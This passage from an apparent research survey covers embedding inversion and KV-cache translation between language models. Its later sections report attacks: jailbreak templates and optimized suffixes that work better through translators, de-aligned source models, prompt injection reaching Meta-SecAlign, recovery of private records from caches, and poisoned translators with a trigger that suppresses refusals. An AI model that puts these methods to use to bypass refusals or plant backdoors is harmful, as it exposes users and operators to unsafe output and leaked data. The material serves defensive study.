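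They then used ZSInvert, an inversion method, to try to recover text from 50 emails of the defunct energy company Enron. ZSInvert has a language model propose texts and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the vector. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email. Some contained names, dates or financial details. For example, a notice that an expense report was ready for approval became a sentence about an upcoming expense statement.

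The 80% figure is the share of emails for which GPT-4o classified the reconstruction as leaking any information, not the share that the attack could read. A vague but correct topic might be enough to count as a leak. The experiment shows that translation preserves the subject of many emails and sometimes more, but the results are far less precise than the exact recovery that Vec2Text can achieve with a known encoder.

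### A linear map in ten minutes

Five months later, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adversarial training with a linear map. The method centers each encoder's vectors and scales them to length one. It then groups them into 20 clusters and matches the clusters of the two encoders by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others from the same encoder. The two encoders' texts must share themes, but none of the texts need to be the same.

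The matched cluster centers serve as anchors, as in the relative representations of Moschella's group. The method pairs each source vector with the average of the 50 target vectors whose relations to the anchors are most like its own. It then fits a first map to these approximate pairs by solving the orthogonal Procrustes problem. To refine the map, it repeatedly translates the source vectors, finds their new neighbors and fits the map again.

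Dar used 60,000 texts from Natural Questions, which left about 26,000 vectors per encoder for fitting. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. Top-1 accuracy was at least 96% for all 20 ordered pairs of encoders. From GTR to E5, it was 98%, compared with vec2vec's published 84%. In rare cases, runs between GTR and GTE failed, but they still matched about 90% of texts.

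This partially replicates vec2vec's main result with a simpler method. It suggests that much of vec2vec's instability came from its training rather than from differences between the encoders. It doesn't settle how well translation works on unfamiliar text, because the fitting and test texts again came from the same collection.

### When a few texts are known

An attacker who knows the texts behind some of the stolen vectors can fit a translator with ordinary least squares. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) trained a generator on public data to turn their own encoder's vectors back into text, then fitted a matrix that maps the victim's vectors to theirs. With 1,000 known pairs of texts and vectors, the attack scored 38 to 46 on six encoders, including two from OpenAI. These are ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest sequence of words that two texts share, on a scale up to 100. The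 generator scored 54 on its own encoder's vectors, so translation accounted for only 8 to 16 points of the shortfall from 100.

With a single pair, the attack scored about 10, hardly better than the 7 for random vectors, though the paper also describes one pair as enough for a partly successful attack. As with the refusal maps, least squares can only produce combinations of the target vectors it was fitted on. With one pair, every translated vector is a multiple of the same vector, so the generator receives almost no information about the particular text. With 30 pairs, the score exceeded 20.

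Later methods make other demands. Raelijohn and colleagues describe Zero2Text (2026), which needs no known pairs but must query the victim's encoder. It uses the answers to keep improving a ridge map between the attacker's encoder and the victim's. The requirements of the main methods are:

| Method | Must query the victim's encoder | Known texts with their vectors | Stolen vectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
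| Vec2Text | Yes | None beyond its own queries | One |
| ZSInvert, Zero2Text | Yes | None | One |
| ALGEN | No | Up to 1,000 | One |
| vec2vec | No | None | About 50,000 for good results |
| mini-vec2vec | No | None | About 26,000 in the tests |

A small database with a private encoder is probably the best protected, as long as the attacker can't query the encoder and has no known pairs. A large database is less protected, and a few hundred leaked pairs can expose a small one too.

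### Adding noise

A database owner can add random noise to every vector. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number has little effect on ordinary uses of the embeddings but greatly reduces Vec2Text's accuracy. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this defense against an attacker who adapts to it. They measured accuracy with BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. On GTR embeddings, Vec2Text scored 0.63 without noise and 0.13 with noise, or 0.19 if it was trained on noisy vectors. When they first cleaned the vectors with a denoising network, the score was 0.49.

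Their attacker never sees a clean vector. The denoiser h learns from noisy vectors y by minimizing an estimate of its error,

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

where σ is the noise level, d the number of dimensions, and div h(y) measures how strongly the output follows changes in the input. A denoiser that simply copies y has a first term of zero, but its divergence is d, so its estimated error is dσ². This is exactly the expected squared length of the noise. The attacker does have to query the noisy encoder, so the result doesn't cover a database whose encoder is out of reach.

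More noise weakens the attacks but also makes the embeddings less useful. In tests by Chen and colleagues on text-ada-002, noise of 0.05 per number cut ALGEN's ROUGE-L from 38 to 21 and accuracy on a three-way classification task from 74.5% to 49.5%.

Differential privacy adds noise to formally limit how much the output can depend on any one record. Its parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) measured how the noise affects search quality using nDCG@10, which scores the top ten results from 0 to 1. Unprotected search scored 0.30 to 0.73 on his benchmarks. At ε = 1, the score was at most 0.011. Search quality stayed intact only at ε = 32,768, which is too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. At that setting, an attacker could match at least 99.5% of the noisy vectors to the originals.

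A looser kind of differential privacy did better in ALGEN's tests. Under this defense, the attack scored 11 to 13, about the same as for random vectors, although the paper concludes that no defense worked. At the weakest setting, classification accuracy hardly changed. The defense seems to have stopped this attack, but vectors that can still be classified must contain information that another attack might recover. The tests didn't measure search performance.

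### Secret rotations

A secret rotation seems to avoid the trade-off because it preserves angles, so search results don't change if the owner rotates both documents and queries. To an attacker, the rotated vectors look like the output of an unknown encoder. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that a rotation cut Vec2Text's ROUGE-L score (on a 0–1 scale) from 0.207 to 0.073. The score rose to 0.215 when the attacker used the key, which a thief might find on the same server as the vectors. A secret scaling factor is even weaker. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo it by scaling every vector to length one.

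An attacker can match stolen vectors to their text without finding the key. Kurilenko fitted a Procrustes map from known pairs of original and rotated vectors, reduced to 192 dimensions. He then searched for the paragraph behind each stolen vector in a collection of 100,500 paragraphs that included it. The correct paragraph ranked first 53.5% of the time with 50 pairs and 99.8% of the time with 100. The rotation itself doesn't reduce search quality, but halving the dimensions, as this scheme does, lowered nDCG@10 by up to 0.053.

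*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested more elaborate versions that give each group of users its own secret transformation. One of them, Trans-RAG (Liu et al., 2026), combines a rotation with steps such as shuffling and a mild nonlinearity. These schemes were good at keeping one group's documents out of another's search results, but a user with a few hundred known pairs could recover the original embeddings.

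Nouyep and colleagues note that methods for aligning spaces without pairs may make even these unnecessary. For a plain rotation, this follows because mini-vec2vec clusters and matches vectors using only distances and angles within each space, which a rotation preserves, and the map it fits accounts for the rotation. Apart from random choices in the algorithm, it should do equally well with or without the secret rotation. It would still need enough stolen vectors and similar text to compare them with.

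Kurilenko therefore divides the documents into cells and gives each cell its own rotation. A short part of each vector stays unrotated so that the system can find likely matches. Search quality stayed within 0.009 of the original. In one test, the overlap between recovered and original words fell from 0.665 to 0.242 when the attacker lacked the key. With eight known pairs and a longer unrotated part, the attacker regained much of the lost overlap.

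### Imperfect translation and encryption

Translation can also protect a search query from the server that receives it. In STEER (*Transform Before You Query*, 2025), the user embeds the query with a local encoder and translates the embedding into the server's space. The translation is close enough to find the right documents but loses details that inversion needs. Vec2Text's ROUGE-L fell from 77 to between 18 and 22, while the top 300 search results contained only about 1% fewer of the relevant documents. An inverter trained on translated queries might recover more, as Wang's did with noisy vectors. STEER doesn't protect the stored documents.

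Encryption removes the geometry that translators rely on. When *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) fed encrypted vectors to a language model, the model produced fluent text unrelated to the original. But encrypted vectors are hard to search without decrypting them. In Kurilenko's tests, encrypting only the query and scoring 128 candidate documents took 2.4 to 3 seconds, and the server sent back about 30 megabytes per search.

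## 2025–2026: translating KV caches between language models

A KV cache contains vectors for every token at every layer, so it is much larger than a text embedding. A language model can generate an answer from it. Since 2025, researchers have built translators that convert one model's KV cache into another's, so the second model can continue from a text that only the first has processed.

### What a KV cache holds

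Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. For the token at position p, a head computes a key kₚ and a value vₚ. When the model generates a new token, the head also computes a query q, and its output is

Σₚ aₚ vₚ, where aₚ = exp(q · kₚ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(q · kᵣ / √d)

and d is the number of entries in a key. The keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the values determine what it contributes. Neither changes as the text grows, so the model stores them and doesn't need to process the text again.

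Filling the cache with the prompt is called prefill, and it takes longer for larger models and longer prompts. Heo and colleagues measured a prefill time of 7.0 seconds for Qwen3 32B with a 32,768-token prompt on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. A model can reuse its own cache but normally not another model's, which may have a different number of layers and different axes. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CacheBridge* that many services switch from a cheap model to a more capable one partway through a conversation. The second model then has to repeat the prefill for the whole conversation.

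Attention also makes some translation errors much more harmful than others. Suppose the query is (4, 0), two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we ignore the division by √d. The first token then gets a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 0.98. If a translator changes that token's key to (1, 1), the weight stays the same, but an error of the same size that changes the key to (0, 0) lowers the weight to 0.5.

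### NVIDIA's ridge translator

Heo's group at NVIDIA fits separate ridge regressions for the keys and values of each head in the target model. The source and target models come from the same family and split text into the same tokens, so each source token has an exact counterpart in the target.

Keys need extra care because most current models mark a token's position by rotating its key, a technique called rotary position embedding (RoPE). If every position added 90 degrees, the key (1, 0) would become (0, 1) at position 1 and (−1, 0) at position 2. Real models rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds. The translation has four steps:

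1. Undo the source model's rotation of each key. This is exact, and values need no such step because RoPE doesn't rotate them.
2. For each target layer, take the source layers that predicted it best on the calibration data, and join the vectors of all their heads into one long vector x.
3. Compute each target head's key as Wx + b, with its own matrix W and offset b. Values have separate matrices.
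4. Rotate the new key by the target model's own angle for that position.

The translator from Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B uses eight source layers. Each has eight heads with 128 numbers per key, so x has 8,192 entries. The whole translator has 1.07 billion parameters, and fitting it on 500 passages of educational web text took under an hour. Using eight source layers instead of one raised R² from 0.56 to 0.79 for keys and from 0.32 to 0.65 for values.

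The benefit of removing the rotation is mostly theoretical so far. A version fitted directly on rotated keys did about as well on short prompts, but the group prefers the position-free version because it should extend to longer ones. Omitting the last step reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, from 78% to 26%, about the level of guessing.

### What 73–98% means

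Heo and colleagues measure retention, the target model's accuracy with the translated cache divided by its native accuracy. Besides MMLU, the tests included HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest ending to a short passage, and GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems that the model solves step by step. Retention in percent was:

| Source → target | Average of five tests | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
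|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6 | 97.6 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 87.5 | 95.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 76.2 | 93.3 | 69.4 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 72.8 | 94.4 | 73.3 | 18.2 |
| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 44.2 | 68.0 | 32.0 | 3.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 41.6 | 58.7 | 32.7 | 1.6 |

The reported range of 73–98% covers only the first four pairs. The averages also overstate how well the translator works, because guessing on MMLU already gives about 25% accuracy, roughly a third of these models' native scores.

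In all six pairs, the larger model with a translated cache did worse on both MMLU and GSM8K than the smaller source model that had read the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on its own, but the 70B model solved only 15% using the 8B model's translated cache. On HellaSwag, however, the first four pairs all beat their source models. So handing a conversation to a stronger model may not improve the answer, at least when the stronger model has only the translated cache.

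The two failures are hard to explain. On HellaSwag text, the translated keys of these pairs had an R² of −7.8 and −3.2, far worse than always guessing the mean. Replacing each matrix with a small nonlinear network (an MLP) raised HellaSwag retention to 92% and 96%, which suggests that the linear fit extrapolated badly. Baser and colleagues instead blame the handling of RoPE for the 8B-to-14B failure. Their ridge translator reached 68% on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K when they reapplied the target's rotation, compared with 72% and 88% natively. But they also standardized the source vectors, because the ordinary fit was numerically unstable for Ministral, so the rotation may not fully explain the failure.

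In the best pair, the choice of calibration data had a modest effect on benchmark scores, though none of the benchmarks tests whether a model refuses a request. Fitting on programming exercises instead of web text made no difference on MMLU but lowered the score by 5 points on HellaSwag and by 7 on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

### Is translation faster?

Heo and colleagues report that translation is 2.7 to 25 times faster than prefill. The speedup was largest when translating from Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B with 32,768 tokens, which took 0.28 seconds instead of 7.0. These figures exclude the time to deliver the translated cache to the program that runs the target model.

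Qu's group timed the complete handoff on a working server for the same pair of models. With 8,000 tokens, the ridge translator took 2.8 times as long as prefill. Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline, since prefill took about 0.4 seconds on this server and 1.2 seconds in NVIDIA's test. CacheBridge, a translator Qu's group built in response, was about six times faster than prefill at 32,000 tokens but slower below roughly 2,000, so their system uses prefill for short conversations.

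### Other designs

Cache-to-Cache (Fu and colleagues, October 2025) merges the source model's cache with one that the target model has computed from the same text. This can give the target additional information, but as Qu and colleagues note, it saves no prefill. Mixture-of-Translators, from *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026), chooses among several translators for each token. It injects the result into only some of the target's layers, so the target still has to process the text to fill in the others. It kept 95% of native accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers, averaged over models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

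CacheBridge keeps the ridge method but predicts each target head from only one head in each selected source layer. For Qwen3 14B to 32B, this shrinks the translator from 4 GB to 0.5 GB. It then adjusts the value matrices so that the attention outputs, Σₚ aₚ vₚ, are closer to the native ones. Across five pairs of models and ten tests, this adjustment raised average retention from 72% to almost 100%. Heo's group had already found that similarity of attention outputs predicted HellaSwag retention better than R² did, with a correlation of 0.57 across pairs.

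KV-Lingo, by Castin and colleagues (2026), also starts from least squares but then trains on the target model's predictions. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) implements a version with one matrix for the keys and one for the values of each layer. The second stage minimizes

average over answer tokens of KL(p_native ‖ p_translated)

where the two p's are the target model's probabilities for the next token with its own cache and with the translated one, and KL measures how far apart they are. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of loss and illustrates it with the text "The access code is 7314". If the target then has to continue "The code is", the loss is low only when the translated cache makes 7314 as likely as the native cache does. Such a loss would also penalize a lost refusal,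 but only if the training prompts include requests that the target refuses.

*BridgeKV* (2026) trains its translator so that a small target model predicts what the large source model would. This lets the target benefit from the source's greater ability, but it could presumably also pass on weaker refusals if the source has them, since that part of the loss doesn't refer to the target's own behavior.

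All the linear designs translate token by token, which doesn't work if one model splits a word into two tokens and the other into three. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison et al., 2026) addresses this with SwaT, a small transformer. SwaT starts from the target model's tokens for the text and uses attention to look up relevant information in the source model's cache. It aligns the two sets of tokens by the characters they cover, and a target token can use only source tokens that end no later than it does. Training combines direct matching of the target's native cache with a loss on correct answers. SwaT still needs the text to split it into the target's tokens, but the target model doesn't process the text.

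For ten pairs of models from different families, average retention ranged from 92% to 143%. A figure above 100% means the target did better with the translated cache than with its own, usually because the source model was stronger. The 143% figure came from translating the cache of an 8-billion-parameter model for a 3-billion-parameter model. High retention therefore shows that a translated cache is useful, but not that the target behaves as it would with its own cache.

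### A test bed with 24 settings

Baser and colleagues (November 2026) examined whether translation preserves safety. They used three pairs of models trained to refuse harmful requests: Qwen3 14B to 32B, Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, and Ministral 3 8B to 14B. For each pair, they fitted four types of translator (ridge, MLP, CacheBridge and SwaT), once on educational web text from FineWeb-Edu and once on chat conversations from UltraChat, giving 24 settings. They left out KV-Lingo because it has no public code.

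In every setting, the source model processes the whole prompt except its last token. The target model processes only that token and then generates the answer from the translated cache.

The researchers used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with a classifier that determines whether an answer complies with the request. They used MMLU and GSM8K to measure whether the model could still do ordinary tasks. To test for significance, they looked at the requests whose outcome differed between the two runs and checked whether more of them changed from refusal to compliance than the other way round.

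### Harmful requests when nobody attacks

The simplest test sent the HarmBench requests as they are, with no tricks and an ordinary source model. Natively, the target models complied with 18.8% (Qwen), 30.0% (Llama) and 25.0% (Ministral). The table gives the change through each translator, in percentage points, along with the change in GSM8K accuracy:

| Target | Translator | HarmBench, web text | HarmBench, chat | GSM8K, web text | GSM8K, chat |
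|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Ridge | +1.7 | +8.8 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| | CacheBridge | +1.2 | +6.2 | −9.6 | −10.8 |
| | MLP | +4.6 | +12.5 | −8.0 | −5.2 |
| | SwaT | −7.5 | +7.1 | −8.0 | −4.4 |
| Llama | Ridge | −15.8 | −7.9 | −22.4 | −43.2 |
| | CacheBridge | −12.1 | +3.3 | −29.2 | −20.0 |
| | MLP | −6.7 | +16.7 | −14.8 | −19.2 |
| | SwaT | +13.3 | +5.4 | −46.0 | −14.0 |
| Ministral | Ridge | +10.0 | +9.2 | −14.4 | −11.6 |
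| | CacheBridge | +5.8 | +2.5 | −9.2 | −12.0 |
| | MLP | +7.9 | +7.9 | −5.2 | −4.0 |
| | SwaT | +12.1 | +24.6 | −2.0 | +2.4 |

Compliance rose in 19 settings, and the rise was significant in 13. In seven of these, the target with a translated cache also complied significantly more often than the source model alone. For example, the two Ministral models complied with 29% and 25% of the requests on their own, but the target complied with almost 50% when it used the translated cache. A more compliant source model can't explain these seven results, so the translation itself must have weakened refusal.

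On Llama, four translators significantly reduced compliance with harmful requests. Two of these reductions disappeared when the model chose its words with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely one. In these settings, the target refused 5–7% of a set of harmless requests, about the same as without translation, so it hadn't simply begun to refuse everything. Translation error therefore doesn't consistently make harmful answers more likely, but an operator can't assume that it will be harmless.

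Every translator lowered MMLU accuracy, by 3.0 to 14.4 points, and all lowered GSM8K accuracy except Ministral with SwaT fitted on chat, which also had the largest rise in compliance. Translators that lowered GSM8K accuracy more tended to raise compliance less. Choosing a translator by its accuracy would therefore not have led to a safe one, and might have led to the least safe one.

Fitting on chat produced a larger shift toward compliance than fitting on web text in 8 of the 12 combinations of model pair and translator. This is surprising because the test prompts are in chat format, so they resemble UltraChat more than web text. The reason may be that ordinary conversations cover the format well but contain few refusals. The same kind of gap also weakened the refusal maps of Armstrong's group.

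Compliance also rose significantly in 15 of 24 settings where a larger model's cache was translated for a smaller model in the same family. Between families, where only SwaT works, it rose significantly with four of six translators. The largest increase, 32.9 points, was with the translator from Qwen3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, although GSM8K accuracy also fell there, from 88% to 30%.

### Repeated handoffs

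A conversation may switch models more than once, and a translator then has to work on a cache that another translator has already altered. Baser's group passed harmless prompts back and forth between the two models of each pair up to six times, without adding text between handoffs. After three handoffs, GSM8K accuracy had fallen significantly in all 24 settings. After six, it had fallen by 28.0 to 92.4 points, and in 16 settings the model solved at most a tenth of the problems.

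This collapse may not show up on MMLU. After three handoffs through either of the Qwen CacheBridge translators, GSM8K accuracy fell from about 91% to 8%, but MMLU accuracy was still 71%. An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas a GSM8K solution needs many correct tokens in a row. If a model got each token right 98% of the time and never recovered from an error, it would get only 13% of 100-token solutions right. The damaged model also kept answering instead of refusing, so monitoring for unusual refusals wouldn't detect the problem either.

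Heo and colleagues had reported that translation was stable in conversations that alternated between Qwen3 14B and 32B. On CoQA, a test with questions about a passage, the larger model's disadvantage grew by only 1.7 points over ten turns. But CoQA answers are usually a few words long, so the test resembles MMLU more than GSM8K. Baser's figures, however, may overstate the damage in ordinary use, because real conversations add new text between handoffs and the target model processes some of it itself.

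### Reuse between versions of one model

Two versions of one model can have representations so similar that one can use the other's cache without a translator. *DroidSpeak*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, shares caches between fine-tuned variants this way, and the target model recomputes selected layers. The answers can still change, as *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) found in tests of five pairs of closely related models.

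Using another model's cache can also change what a model refuses. According to Baser's group, *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin and colleagues, October 2026) measured shifts in safety when variants of one base model used each other's caches directly, with no attacker. The paper also developed a repair for the cached values. With no translator involved, a difference in training between the model that reads and the model that answers is evidently enough to cause such shifts.

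Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, studied what happens when a company updates a model but keeps the old caches. In their main test, the model had to find one value in a long list of records. With about 32,000 tokens of records, accuracy in percent was:

| Update | Old model | New model | New model with old cache | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
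| GLM-5.2 → 5.3 | 89.6 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash → Flash-1017 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash → Flash-0731 | 55.7 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B → Instruct-2507 | 0 | 55.2 | 13.0 | 78.3 |

The last column gives the share of the new model's correct answers that became wrong with the old cache. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the old cache raised overall accuracy by correcting 24 wrong answers, but it also made 13 of 49 correct answers wrong. The old Qwen model scored zero because it started writing out its reasoning and ran out of space before answering.

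A ridge translator didn't reliably improve accuracy. It raised accuracy for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 31% to 40% at 32,000 tokens, but lowered it at some shorter lengths. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 512,000 tokens, the new model scored 61% with the untranslated old cache and 40% with the translated one. When two models already share their axes, a fitted translator can add more error than it removes.

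Tao and colleagues also gave the cache of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to its base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for only the value. The base model usually restated the question and scored 0% with its own cache, but it scored 91% at 2,000 tokens with the other model's cache. The cache had passed on the source model's processing of the instruction as well as the records. The study did not test harmful requests, but a source model's tendency to comply with one could plausibly carry over in the same way.

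## 2026: attacks through KV-cache translators

In many of the settings that Baser and colleagues tested, translation alone made harmful answers more common. They also measured how much further an attacker can push this. Their four attacks on refusal differ in what the attacker controls, and only the last requires knowing the translator's weights. Rises are in percentage points:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Settings with a significant rise | Largest rise |
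|---|---|---|---|
| Published templates | The wording of the request | 21 of 24 | 69.2 |
| Switching models | How often the cache changes hands | 16 of 24 | 38.8 |
| De-aligned source | The source model | 24 of 24 | 45.4 |
| Optimized text | The wording, with all weights known | 11 of 24 | 55.0 |

For templates, a setting counts if at least one of ten templates worked significantly better through the translator than natively. The baseline for optimized text is the same kind of attack on the target model alone.

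### Templates and model switching

A jailbreak template is ready-made text, such as a role-play scenario, that an attacker wraps around a harmful request to make a model comply. Baser's group applied ten published kinds of template to 159 HarmBench requests. They compared each result with the target model's native response to the same templated request, so the rise in success rate measures what the handoff adds to the template's effect. On Qwen3 32B, role-play worked for 26.4% of requests natively and 54.7% through the ridge translator fitted on web text. The rise of 69.2 points came from the Llama SwaT translator fitted on chat.

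Of the 240 combinations of template and setting, 93 showed a significant rise, and 79 still did after correction for testing ten templates. In the three settings where no template gained, translation also lowered compliance with plain harmful requests.

Some handoffs outside the 24 settings were even more vulnerable. When the larger Llama model read the request for the smaller one, the success rate of the role-play attack rose from 7.5% to 89.9% through SwaT fitted on chat. In a handoff from Qwen3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 14.5% to 87.4%.

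An attacker may also be able to control how many times a cache is translated, because coding assistants let users change models during a session and the wording of a request can influence which model a router picks. Baser and colleagues sent plain harmful requests and passed the cache back and forth between models up to six times before the last model answered. The largest rise in compliance, 38.8 points, came after two switches with the Ministral SwaT translators fitted on chat. A single switch had already raised compliance by 24.6 points in that setting, so repeated switching accounts for only part of the rise.

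On Qwen and Llama, switching raised compliance significantly with seven of the eight translators fitted on chat but only one of the eight fitted on web text. The group attributes this to the ridge chains fitted on web text losing general ability before they stop refusing. With the Qwen ridge translators fitted on chat, two to five switches raised compliance from 20.0–22.5% to 36–39%, and MMLU accuracy stayed between 66% and 74%. But much of the damage from repeated handoffs shows up on GSM8K and not on MMLU. The harmful answers may therefore be less useful than one would expect from the compliance rate, since HarmBench's classifier mainly checks whether an answer complies.

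### A de-aligned source model

The third attack replaces the source model with a public de-aligned copy and leaves the translator and the target model unchanged. This could happen if an operator downloads such a copy by mistake or lets another company's machines process the prompts. Plain harmful requests then worked significantly better in all 24 settings. The increase ranged from 16.3 to 45.4 points on HarmBench and from 16.0 to 64.9 points on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 direct requests.

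An attacker who has a de-aligned model could ask it the same questions directly, so the attack mainly endangers operators who rely on the larger model to refuse. The larger model may also give more capable answers. One de-aligned copy of Qwen3 14B answered 187 HarmBench requests that Qwen3 32B refused natively. Through the handoff, Qwen3 32B answered 123 of them. With a de-aligned copy from another publisher, it answered 69 of 145 such requests. Qwen3 32B still scored 69% on MMLU and 77% on GSM8K, so routine tests of ability would probably not reveal the change.

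The attack also worked in all 24 settings when the larger model was the source, raising compliance on HarmBench by 20.8 to 59.2 points. Between model families, compliance on StrongREJECT rose significantly with all six SwaT translators, but compliance on HarmBench did not change with two of them. Baser and colleagues consider their results a lower bound, because an attacker who runs the source model could also write arbitrary vectors into its cache.

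### Optimizing text through the translator

The last attack on refusal is white-box. It builds on the method that Zou's group published in 2023, known as GCG, which searches for a piece of text s that makes a model comply when added to a request x. The ordinary version looks for the s that minimizes

−log p(y | x + s)

where p is the target model's probability and y is a compliant opening to the answer. The version for translators minimizes

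−log p(y | M(S(x + s)))

where S(x + s) is the source model's cache for the whole text and M is the translator. This requires the weights of all three networks.

Baser's group used 40 requests that the target refused both natively and through the translator. The ordinary attack succeeded on 65.0% of them for Qwen, 37.5% for Llama and 42.5% for Ministral. The rates through the SwaT translators fitted on chat were 90.0%, 92.5% and 90.0%, respectively.

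Most other translators gave the attacker a smaller advantage or none. On Qwen, attack success through the ridge, CacheBridge and MLP translators ranged from 57.5% to 72.5%, close to the ordinary rate. The attack did significantly better than the ordinary one in 11 of the 24 settings and worse, though not significantly, in four. With 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

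Every Qwen translator has the same source and target models, so SwaT's higher rate must come from SwaT itself. It is the only one of the four designs that is a transformer, which may give the search more to exploit. Carlini's group had shown that text searches often miss solutions that exist, so the ordinary rates are not upper limits.

### Instructions planted in a web page

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model reads for a harmless user. Meta-SecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to resist this. Its prompt format has a separate section for untrusted data, and the model is trained to ignore instructions there.

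Such a model may hand the reading to a cheaper one. In the tests by Baser and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B read both the user's task and the untrusted text, and its translated cache went to Meta-SecAlign, which wrote the answer. They used two benchmarks. In AlpacaFarm, the planted instruction is to print a fixed word, and the attack succeeds if the answer begins with it. TaskTracker plants a whole task, such as a coding request or a harmful question, and another language model judges whether the answer carries it out. Meta-SecAlign followed these percentages of the planted instructions:

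| Model that reads the text | Translator | AlpacaFarm | TaskTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | None | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 31.9 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ridge, web text | 29.7 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ridge, chat | 28.1 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CacheBridge, web text | 26.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CacheBridge, chat | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MLP, web text | 27.3 | 8.7 |
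| Llama 3.2 3B | MLP, chat | 1.9 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SwaT, web text | 29.1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SwaT, chat | 44.2 | 17.6 |

The attacker needs no knowledge of the models or the translator, and the planted text is the same in every row. The highest AlpacaFarm rate, 44.2%, exceeds the 34.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no special defense, when it does the whole task itself. The 1.9% for the MLP translator fitted on chat is not a sign of resistance, since Llama 3.1 8B had a similarly low rate with that translator because it often refused the whole request. On TaskTracker, the same translator had the highest rate for Meta-SecAlign.

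All these figures come from one pair of model sizes. The translators were fitted for the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, and a translator fitted for Meta-SecAlign might preserve more of its defense.

### Recovering a prompt from a translated cache

A KV cache also reveals the text it was computed from. In a model's first layer, attention has not yet mixed in information from other tokens, so a token's value depends only on the token, and its key depends only on the token and its position. Someone who intercepts a translated cache and has the public target model can compare each vector with those the model computes for every token in its vocabulary.

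Baser's group tested this on 500 invented private records, such as medical forms and bank disputes, each with ten fields, including names, social security numbers and diagnoses. With the default translator for Qwen, a ridge regression fitted on web text, the attack recovered 94.6% of the tokens and every field of every record exactly, so the wrong tokens must all have been outside the fields.

The other Qwen and Ministral translators exposed 94.5–100% of tokens. The Llama translators exposed 79.4–94.1%, enough to reveal names and diagnoses but not most strings of digits. Sending only deeper layers would not solve the problem, since simple classifiers trained on public text still recovered 51–86% of tokens from deeper layers of translated Qwen caches.

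This is much more precise than most of the attacks on translated text embeddings, because a KV cache has separate vectors for every token at every layer, while those attacks had a single vector for a whole text. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) had already reconstructed users' inputs from a model's own cache, so translation doesn't cause the leak. But translation doesn't remove it either, and translation lets an attacker use the target model without knowing which source model read the prompt.

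Baser and colleagues argue that any useful translator must reproduce the target's first-layer vectors and will therefore leak the prompt. The Llama results are consistent with this, since those translators leaked the least but also tended to lose the most accuracy on math problems.

### Poisoned translators

Commercial services already fit translators on their customers' data, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the fit. The attacker wants a translator that behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the prompt and then suppresses refusals.

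Even a linear map can do this. In the earlier example, the target model's first coordinate should be −b, and the model refuses when that coordinate is below −0.3. Suppose the source model has a third number g, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and a poisoned translator computes −b + 0.4g. A harmful request with b = 0.5 gives −0.5 without the trigger, and the target refuses. With the trigger it gives −0.1, and the target answers. A harmless request with b = 0 gives 0.4 with the trigger, and the target also answers. Ordinary test data has g = 0, so testing on it doesn't reveal the extra term.

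Baser's group added poisoned examples to the calibration data of the default Qwen translator. With the trigger, compliance on HarmBench was between 38.3% and 49.2%, depending on the weight of the added examples, compared with 20.8% through a clean translator. The translator's R² fell by only 0.02 to 0.03, and accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K did not fall. Without the trigger, the poisoned translator led to harmful answers for about 13.5% of requests, compared with 22.1% for the clean one, so an operator who compared the two without knowing the trigger would prefer the poisoned one.

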